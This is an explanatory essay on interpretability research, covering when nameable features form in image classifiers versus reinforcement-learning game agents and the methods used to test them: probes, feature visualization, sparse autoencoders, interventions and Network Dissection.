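# When meaningful, human-interpretable features form in neural networks, and why some reinforcement-learning agents lack them

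## The question, and the two kinds of network it compares

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Given a photograph, the network performs a long series of simple operations on the numbers that make up the picture and produces an output, such as the name of an object. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. Yet people who examine the intermediate numbers in a trained network often find some that track things they can name. One number rises where the image contains a curve, another where there is fur or a dog's head. A property of the input that a network represents in this way is called a feature.

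Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have many units that a person can name. Agents, which are networks trained by reward to act in a game or some other environment, may have few or none, even when they play well. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compares agents trained by seven different algorithms on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Vision networks nearly always have crisp edge detectors in their first layer, and earlier researchers had found a reliable face detector in a deeper layer of one. The Atari agents had edge detectors only sometimes, and these were blurrier. One agent trained on Seaquest, a game about submarines, had a unit that responded to submarines. The researchers found no such unit in the agents trained by evolutionary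 algorithms, which search by making random changes to the weights. They searched largely by watching videos of the activity inside each network, so they could easily have missed some.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar contrast with another game, CoinRun, where the agent failed only about one level in 200. Feature visualization, which builds an image to excite a chosen unit as strongly as possible, works well on an ImageNet classifier, but past the agent's first layer it produced only shapeless patches of colour. That alone does not prove the features were missing, since the same researchers found nameable ones in this agent by other means. The question is what difference between the two kinds of network explains the contrast.

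The question of when meaningful features form has two senses. The first is about conditions, meaning what must be true of the training data, the task, the training signal or the learning process for such features to arise at all. The best-known proposal is the diversity hypothesis of Hilton and colleagues, that they depend on the variety of the training data. The second sense is about time. Training starts from random weights and may run for billions of steps, and a feature may appear early or late and may later fade. Answering the question in one sense does not settle the other, because a feature might depend on varied data and still appear in the first hour of training.

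The answer matters to anyone who wants to inspect an agent before relying on it. A test score measures how often the agent succeeded, but not which cues on the screen its choices depended on, and a cue that worked in every test may fail in the next unusual situation. If the agent has a feature for each hazard, the inspector can check that the feature is active when the hazard is present and follow its effect on the action. Without such features, there is little to check. This is one of the reasons Hilton and colleagues give for their work. They expect agents trained by reward to be part of increasingly influential AI systems, and want to be able to see how those systems might fail.

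### Convolutional networks

Both kinds of network are usually convolutional, meaning they detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image. The agent trained on Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) is small enough to follow number by number.

Its input is a block of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers: four successive screens, each a grid of brightness values. The first layer has 16 filters. Each filter is a block of 8 × 8 × 4 weights, 256 in all, which fits over a small square of the screen in all four frames at once. The network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

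$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the numbers under the filter, the $w_i$ are the filter's weights, and $b$ is the constant. The result $a$, called an activation, is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights and zero when it does not. The network repeats this calculation at 20 positions across and 20 down, spaced four pixels apart, so each filter produces a 20 × 20 map of activations, called a channel. The layer outputs 16 channels, which are the input to the next layer.

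The second layer works in the same way on the channels of the first, with 32 filters of 4 × 4 positions that move two positions at a time. Each of its activations depends on a square of the screen 20 pixels wide, compared with 8 pixels in the first layer. Stacking layers therefore lets a network respond to larger and more complicated arrangements, starting with edges, then corners made of edges, then perhaps a whole object. The convolutional layers are followed by a fully connected layer, in which each of 256 units takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer below, and then by an output layer.

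Researchers call one of these activations a "unit" or "neuron", and often use the same words for a whole channel. A feature may correspond to one unit or to a direction in a layer, which is a weighted combination of several units that mean little individually.

### Learning from labels

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. For image classification, the standard source of examples has been the part of ImageNet used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid workers online to check what each one showed. Each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, none of which is a broader category containing another. The 2012 edition has 1,431,167 annotated images, about 1.3 million for training and the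 rest for testing.

A classifier for this task has 1,000 outputs, one score per label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the photograph shows a leopard and the network gives "leopard" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The training procedure, called gradient descent, uses calculus to work out how to adjust every weight in the network to lower the penalty slightly. It makes the adjustment, moves on to another batch of photographs, and passes over the whole collection many times.

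When a classifier has a unit for fur, the unit arose because it helped the classifier get labels such as "leopard" right. None of the labels is for a curve or a patch of fur.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning has no right answers to copy. An agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current screen, and chooses an action, such as moving the joystick left. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a single number, which in the Atari experiments is the change in the game score. The aim of training is to make the total reward over the game as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the discounted return from that step to the last step $T$ is

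$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below one.

The policy is the part of an agent that gives a probability to each action in a given situation. The value function estimates the return still to come. In a shooting game, a good value function's estimate drops when an enemy closes in, before the agent loses any points.

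Mnih and colleagues list several reasons this setting is harder for a neural network than classification. The reward is often sparse and noisy, and it can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, whereas in classification each photograph comes with its label. Successive screens are nearly identical, so the examples are far from independent. The agent's own behaviour also determines what data it gets. For example, if its best-rated move changes from left to right, its training examples shift from the left side of the screen to the right.

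Two algorithms account for many of the agents that researchers have examined. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced. It learns action values, which estimate the return from taking each action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value that the network estimates for the best next action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a small share of random moves. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that a later version outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 Atari games and reached over 75% of a professional human player's level on more than half of the 49.

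*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which learns a policy directly, along with a value function. The agent plays for a while, then training makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the value function had estimated, and less probable if they turned out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, before the agent plays again with the new policy. When the policy and the value function are two outputs of one network, as they can be, both depend on the same features in the earlier layers.

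### Two game settings

Atari games have been the common test for such agents since DQN. The Arcade Learning Environment, a software emulator of the console, offers more than 50 of them. Before each 210 × 160 colour image reaches the network, the standard procedure reduces it to 84 × 84 pixels in greyscale and stacks it with the three previous frames, because a single frame does not show motion. The standard network, from the later version of DQN, has three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, which makes it small compared with image classifiers. Researchers use the same design for every game but train a separate copy on each, so an agent that plays Breakout has been trained only on Breakout.

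The agent also receives a simplified version of the score. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, so that they could use the same learning rate for games with very different scoring. They point out that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

Most Atari experiments test an agent on the same game it trained on. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this reveals little about how an agent copes with anything new, and they built CoinRun to separate training from testing. CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level seen from the side. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for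 taking the coin. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

CoinRun uses procedural generation, meaning that a program builds each level at random from rules, starting from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are $2^{32}$ seeds, about 4.3 billion. An experimenter can limit an agent to 100 levels or give it a new one in every game. With no limit, Cobbe and colleagues' agent played roughly two million levels in training. Only the layout changes between levels, while the rules of the game and the set of objects, such as walls, boxes, enemies and saws, stay the same.

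Hilton and colleagues trained their agent on CoinRun with PPO for around two billion steps. The agent receives one 64 × 64 colour image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. Its network has five convolutional layers and outputs ten numbers. Nine are the probabilities of the nine possible actions, and the tenth is the value function. Because the game has only one reward, the tenth number estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted by 0.999 per step. A coin the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps is worth about 0.90 of the full reward, and one it is certain to reach in 500 steps is worth about 0.61.

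### What lies behind the pixels

A latent variable is a property that affects an observation but that the network does not receive directly. In a photograph of an animal, the species is a latent variable because it affects the pixels, as the animal's pose and the light do, but is not recorded in any of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, the position of the ball is a latent variable. The agent receives the ball as a few bright pixels among the 7,056 in each frame, not as a pair of coordinates. The ball's speed is also a latent variable, and no single frame reveals it. A single frame of CoinRun would not reveal its character's speed either, so the game's designers painted two small squares in the corner of the screen whose shades show how fast the character is moving horizontally and vertically.

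Games, unlike photographs, give researchers a record of the true state. Such and colleagues observe that the Atari console's memory holds the whole underlying state of the game in only 1,024 bits, while the agent works from 28,224 brightness values. A researcher can compare the state in memory with the activity of any unit. For a photograph, the nearest equivalent is the category that annotators assigned and, for part of ImageNet, a box around each object of that category.

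A feature is meaningful if it tracks a latent variable that a person can name, and does so across all inputs of interest. A unit whose activation rises in response to the coin in one level of CoinRun and a bare stretch of wall in the next is not meaningful in this sense, even if it is useful to the agent.

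## What makes a feature meaningful, and how that is tested

A researcher who reports that a game-playing agent "has a feature for the coin" may mean any of four things. The first is that the coin's position is decodable, so a simple function can compute it from a layer's activations. The second is that a unit or direction responds selectively to the coin, changing when the coin changes and not when other things do. The third is that people can name what the unit responds to. The fourth is that the network causally uses the unit, so altering it changes the output in the way the unit's meaning predicts.

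Each of these properties can hold without the next. A skilled Breakout player keeps the paddle under the ball, so in recordings of such play, a unit that responds only to the ball also gives a good estimate of where the paddle is. The paddle's position is then decodable although nothing in the layer responds to it. A unit can be selective but impossible to name if its pattern is too faint for the human eye, and image classifiers rely on many such patterns. A unit can also be easy to name but unused. For example, an agent might have a unit that rises with the score at the top of the screen, but if every weight leading out of that unit is zero, removing it would not change the agent's behavior.

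A meaningful feature needs selectivity and a name. Someone who wants to predict what an agent will do needs causal use as well.

### Looking for what excites a unit

The easiest evidence to collect comes from dataset examples. A researcher runs the network on many thousands of real inputs and looks at the ones that activate a unit most strongly. If the top twenty all contain a dog's head, "dog head" is a reasonable first guess. But a unit that detects fur or wet noses might pick out the same twenty pictures, because these things occur together. The top examples also reveal little about the unit's weaker responses. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives an example from small language models. Several features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but their strongest examples suggested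 a narrower role.

Feature visualization gets round the correlations by building the input from scratch. It starts from random noise, works out how each pixel affects the chosen activation $a$, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure repeats this step hundreds of times while the network's weights stay fixed. To study a direction $v$ instead of a single unit, it increases $v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of the layer's activations. Without further constraints, the result is often a noisy pattern that activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognisable, so researchers usually penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or shift the image slightly at each step.

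If the finished image has a snout and no grass, the unit can activate without grass. However, the constraints may have made the image tidier, and it may be unlike any input the network receives in use. A shapeless result, such as those from the CoinRun agent, could mean either that the unit has no nameable meaning or that the search failed to find it.

### Linear probes and their controls

Researchers using either of those methods start with a unit and look for its meaning, but with a linear probe they start with a concept, such as the paddle's horizontal position $z$, and look for it in the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of work "concept-based" and calls work that starts from the network's parts "reverse engineering".

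The researcher collects screens with known positions $z_n$, runs the network on each, and records the activations $h_n$ of one layer. Ridge regression then finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_n (z_n - w \cdot h_n - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the sample. The network itself does not change. The researcher then makes predictions $\hat z_n$ for screens that the probe has not seen, and reports

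$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (z_n - \hat z_n)^2}{\sum_n (z_n - \bar z)^2}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average position. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

A high score need not show that the network learned anything. Take a row of 84 pixels in which the paddle is a single bright pixel, so that $p_i$ is 1 at the paddle's position and 0 elsewhere. Then

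$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{84} i \, p_i$$

A probe's score needs to be compared with that of the same probe trained on raw pixels, because some features can be recovered without the network. Suppose the paddle's position in a row of pixels is marked by a pixel with value 1, and the rest are 0. The position is then a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight $i$ on pixel $i$. If the paddle is at position 30, every term is zero except 30 × 1. A linear probe with a negligible penalty therefore scores perfectly on the raw image. The same is true for speed when the input contains successive frames, because the difference between two such sums is also a weighted sum of pixels.

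Some variables pass that test. The distance between ball and paddle, for example, is not a weighted sum of pixels. A weighted sum would add one amount for the ball's position and another for the paddle's. One pair of screens might show both objects at position 1 on the first screen and both at position 2 on the second. Another pair might show the ball at 1 and the paddle at 2 on the first screen, and the reverse on the second. A weighted sum would give both pairs the same total, because each object appears once at each position in both pairs. But the true distances add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

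Even so, a probe's high score for distance in a hidden layer would not prove that the network learned to represent distance. If $x_b$ and $x_p$ are the two positions, the distance equals $\max(0, x_b - x_p) + \max(0, x_p - x_b)$. Each term is a weighted sum with negative results replaced by zero, which is what the layers of such a network compute, trained or not. A wide layer with random weights contains many such sums, and a probe may be able to combine them to get the distance. The researcher should therefore also probe an untrained network of the same design, preferably several with different random weights.

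To test the probe itself, the researcher shuffles the labels, so that each screen has the position from some other screen, and trains the probe again. If the probe has more weights than examples, it may fit these meaningless labels almost perfectly on the training screens, which shows how much it can memorise. On unseen screens it should score about zero or lower. With games, it is better to swap the labels of whole games than of single frames, because this can also reveal whether frames from one game are in both the training and test sets. If they are, the probe can score well above zero, because successive frames are nearly identical and it can recognise a moment from training and repeat the label it learned there, even a wrong one. Keeping each game entirely in one set prevents this.

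A probe that beats all three controls shows that training made the variable easier to decode. It doesn't show that later layers use the variable, in either Atari agents or world models, because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, probes detect correlations, not causes.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units are hard to name because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit in a language model that responds to city names, date formats and fragments of computer code.

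Units may be polysemantic because the features do not line up with individual units. Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and two features, fur and wheels. If A = 2 × fur + wheels and B = fur + 2 × wheels, both units are polysemantic. But the layer has as many units as features, and (2A − B)/3 recovers fur exactly.

A second possible cause is that there are more features than units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition and demonstrate it in a very small network. Its input is a list $x$ of features, each of which is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and rebuild it as

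$$x' = \max(0,\; W^{T} h + b)$$

The network is trained to minimize squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. When it has five features to represent in two dimensions, the result depends on how often the features are absent. If all five are always present, the network represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. If each is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

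In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. If each arrow has length one, a feature at full strength causes a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each neighbour. It causes negative readings for the other two features, which the formula replaces with zero. Setting $b$ to −0.31 cancels the false readings but also lowers the true one, which longer arrows can make up for. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active at once, their false readings add up to 0.62, and $b$ cancels only half of that. Such errors add little to the average error when features rarely occur together.

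Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. Networks also replace negative values with zero separately in each unit, which somewhat favors lining features up with units. Still, classifiers can have too few units to give each feature its own. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from only 512 numbers. So an agent whose individual units look meaningless may still have meaningful directions.

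### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions without a list of concepts to start from. Its encoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions $d_j$, the entries of its dictionary:

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + c), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_j$, so that only a few entries are active for any input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values. The researcher then interprets each entry from its dataset examples, in the same way as a unit.

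The entries an autoencoder learns may not match how the network represents its inputs. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a hypothetical network that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough autoencoder could learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each entry would be easy to name, but the list would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

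### Interpretable results from random networks

A large autoencoder can have tens of thousands of entries, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers often get a language model to describe them and then score the descriptions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores can distinguish a trained network from one that has learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding.

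Heap and colleagues compared each trained model with three random versions. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step. To create a case with nothing to find, they also ran the trained model with a new random embedding each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent input.

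They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder's dictionary had 64 entries for every dimension of the layer, with 32 active at a time. They drew 100 entries from each autoencoder, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote an explanation for each. In the main test, "fuzzing", the Llama model received passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the entry. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

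In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings stayed near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar. The smallest models showed a clearer gap, with lower scores for the random versions. This fits an earlier finding by other researchers that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

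Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. If the input is already a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$ with most of $z$ zero, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, a sparse combination of the columns of $WD$ with the same coefficients $z$. Their small-scale experiments indicate that random layers may also make data look sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect matters more.

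Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, and it tended to be lower in the random ones because many entries responded to only one or a few tokens. An entry that responds to a single word is easy to describe, but it can exist without any learning. Automated scores, like probe results, therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

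Heap and colleagues studied one family of models and one kind of text, and they cite contrasting work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Their explanation is that a rare word often corresponds to a concept, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. The overlap between trained and random networks may therefore be smaller in game-playing agents, but confirming this requires running the control.

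### Saliency maps and interventions

Dataset examples, probes and autoencoders do not show whether the network uses the features they find. A saliency map comes a little closer to showing this. The researcher picks an output $y$, such as the score for "jump", calculates $|\partial y / \partial x_i|$ for every pixel $x_i$, and displays the results as a picture. The brightest areas are where a tiny change would affect the output most. The map does not show whether an area matters because of its colour, shape or position, and it applies to only one input.

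The map can also miss something important. Suppose the output is $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, where $x$ is the brightness of a coin. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and dimming the coin slightly has no effect, so the coin is blank on the map even though removing it would drop the output to 0.

An intervention directly tests whether a feature affects the network's output. The researcher runs the network up to a chosen layer, changes one unit's activation or shifts the layer's activations along one direction, and then runs the remaining layers. A unit's new activation might be zero, its average, or its value on a different input. Editing the weights makes the change permanent, so the researcher can watch the agent play whole games with it, as researchers later did in CoinRun.

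The effect of changing a unit has to match the unit's supposed meaning. If a unit detects saws, silencing it should make the agent run into saws, but the agent should still avoid enemies and find the coin. A general drop in performance would show only that the change did damage, so it helps to compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. If silencing the unit has no effect, the result is hard to interpret because other units may carry the same information. If the unit is polysemantic, silencing it removes several features at once.

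### Features that people cannot name

In most of these methods, a person names the feature as the last step. One objection is that the word "feature" then presupposes a list of human concepts, which the network may not share. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining features as human-understandable properties because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised. They preferred to define a feature as any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit, though they admit this definition is slightly circular.

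*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* extends this objection. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a bundle of breeds. A computation may depend on something like a loop counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A network might also follow the rule for moving a chess knight without any part of it representing that rule. The paper's author later commented that the title should have been more confident.

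The hardest case comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace many of them to real patterns in the data. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make:

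$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features help a network classify ordinary photographs. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class. They then gave it that class as its new label. The new labels followed a fixed rule, so every altered cat might be labelled "dog", for example. To a person, every photograph looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on these relabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

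The new network scored 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 64.4%. If the network had learned what people see, it would have called real cats dogs and scored close to zero, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a classifier relies on these patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

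A version of the experiment with new labels chosen at random gave higher accuracy, 63.3% on CIFAR-10. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that some of this accuracy came from faint traces of visible features. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% after training on the random version, but only 6.81%, below chance, after training on the fixed-rule version, so these traces don't explain the fixed-rule result.

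In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fooled one network but almost never fooled another. A network trained on these examples with switched labels scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the examples contained no useful patterns. He also called the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all the real data. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that their argument requires only that some do.

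Other replies question whether the patterns are as alien as they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small patterns bound up with robust ones, and so may be easier to interpret than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 suggesting that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. A small change to the input could slightly alter the activations of many unrelated features, and these errors would add up, so the change would look like noise even if each feature were interpretable.

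Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust patterns are useful outside training with labels. They made one version of CIFAR-10 containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version using ordinary classification and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. A linear probe then measured how well each network's activations separated the classes. Under the least favourable method, networks trained on the robust images still reached 79% of the accuracy of those trained on ordinary photographs, while networks trained on the non-robust images reached 31%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust patterns shortcuts tied to one way of training. If they are right, whether people can name a network's features depends partly on its training signal,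 and an agent trained by reward could have its own shortcuts.

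## What image classifiers learn

Researchers have studied InceptionV1 more closely than almost any other ImageNet classifier. The 2014 network, also called GoogLeNet, has about 6.8 million weights and roughly 7,000 units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that after thousands of hours studying individual units, they were convinced that the typical unit, or in some cases direction, is understandable. They acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed. Sceptics suspected that a supposed dog detector might respond only to fur, or to some pattern people cannot see.

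### From edges to dog heads

The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of edge detectors and units that respond to a contrast between two colours. Some units in the second layer respond to an edge at a certain angle regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. The third layer adds lines, corners and tiny curves, and the fourth adds small circles and triangles. The fifth has units for fur, very small heads, and the boundaries between objects. These five layers have 1,056 units in total.

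A person might have guessed most of these features, but the high-low frequency detectors surprised the researchers. These units respond to image patches with fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. In a photograph with a blurred background, that combination often marks the edge of an object, and boundary detectors in the next layer use it.

Olah and colleagues traced how deeper layers of the network detect a dog's head. About a hundred of the ImageNet labels are breeds of dog, so the network has many units for dogs. Over three layers, one group of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored group to heads facing right, with negative weights between the two. Later units have positive weights from both groups, so they respond to a head facing either way. The weights also depend on position, so a unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side.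 The network would not need this arrangement to detect fur alone or a jumble of fur, eyes and snout.

### One curve detector, test by test

Units that detect curves suit a more thorough investigation because curves are simple to draw and the units are only a few layers from the input. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of these units in the fifth layer, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They studied unit 379 the most.

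Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded varied images. The unit therefore probably doesn't respond as strongly to anything else, but this test shows little about its weaker responses.

For those, the researchers used real photographs. Unit 379 was active in 11% of cases, and many of the images that activated it most strongly were of clocks. To find out whether it was a clock detector, they calculated each contribution from the layer below by multiplying the activation there by the weight connecting it to unit 379. They then used feature visualization to draw what the contributions represented, and the drawings showed curves.

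Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. His four groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. The images that activated the unit most strongly were reliably curves, but such strong activations were extremely rare, and many images that activated the unit weakly had no curve that he could see. To judge how much the weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs, which gives its share of the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of that average.

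They attribute the remaining 45% to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, citing drawings of the contributions that showed subtle curves in many of these images. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the layer below has its own curve detectors, and a drawing made from its activations might show a curve where the photograph barely has one.

When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve-detecting unit, its activation fell and that of the unit for the next orientation rose. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised unit 379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect than curves. One weakness was that a barely visible change in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

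The remaining tests examine the weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each small curve detector in the fourth layer to each larger one in the fifth. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The larger detector therefore becomes active when small curves line up along a longer one. Small detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights. In the next layer, the units that depend on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect.

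Finally, the team built curve detectors by setting every weight by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these detectors respond to artificial curves in roughly the same way as the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The original network also has many small weights whose role the team does not understand, but a good approximation seems possible without them.

Few other units have passed so many tests. Cammarata and colleagues expected the work to take a week, but it took months. For most units, the only evidence is a visualization and some dataset examples, which they believe are usually enough to tell what a unit mainly does.

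### Counting the units that match a concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic way to count interpretable units, because detailed studies of chosen units cannot show how common they are. The team assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

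The method runs the network on every image and finds the activation level that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and marks the area above that level, $M$. If $L$ is the area that people labelled with some concept, the score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined area, both added up over the whole collection:

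$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

A unit counts as a detector if its best intersection over union (IoU) score is above 0.04, and it is named after the concept that gave that score.

This threshold is low. If $M$ and $L$ are equally large, a unit can pass with only about 8% of its marked area on the concept. But high scores are hard to get because each unit marks so few pixels. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the unit marks 0.5%, all inside the concept, the score is only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

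The labels can also mislead, because the method can only assign labels from its own list. In InceptionV1, the closest match for one unit was "cat", but the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

To check the method against human judgement, the researchers used AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on photographs of places. Earlier volunteers had written a short description of each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most. New raters then judged whether the description fitted. If it did, the unit counted as interpretable, and raters also judged the label from Network Dissection. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give the results by type of concept:

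| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour or texture | Part, object or scene | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 | 151 | 71% |

The middle columns leave out a few units, which detect materials. The last column is a share of the interpretable units only. Overall, raters could name 64% of the units, though they saw only the strongest responses.

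### Random rotations and other training tasks

Bau and colleagues also asked whether single units are easier to name than random mixtures of units. An earlier paper had claimed there was no difference. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them. As in the earlier example of fur and wheels, the rotation loses no information, since reversing it recovers the original units.

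After the rotation, the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues also found a drop in a version trained on ImageNet. When they retrained the layers above the rotated units, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% with the original units. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well but differ greatly in how many of their units a person can name, so a good score in image classification or a game is not evidence that a network has nameable units.

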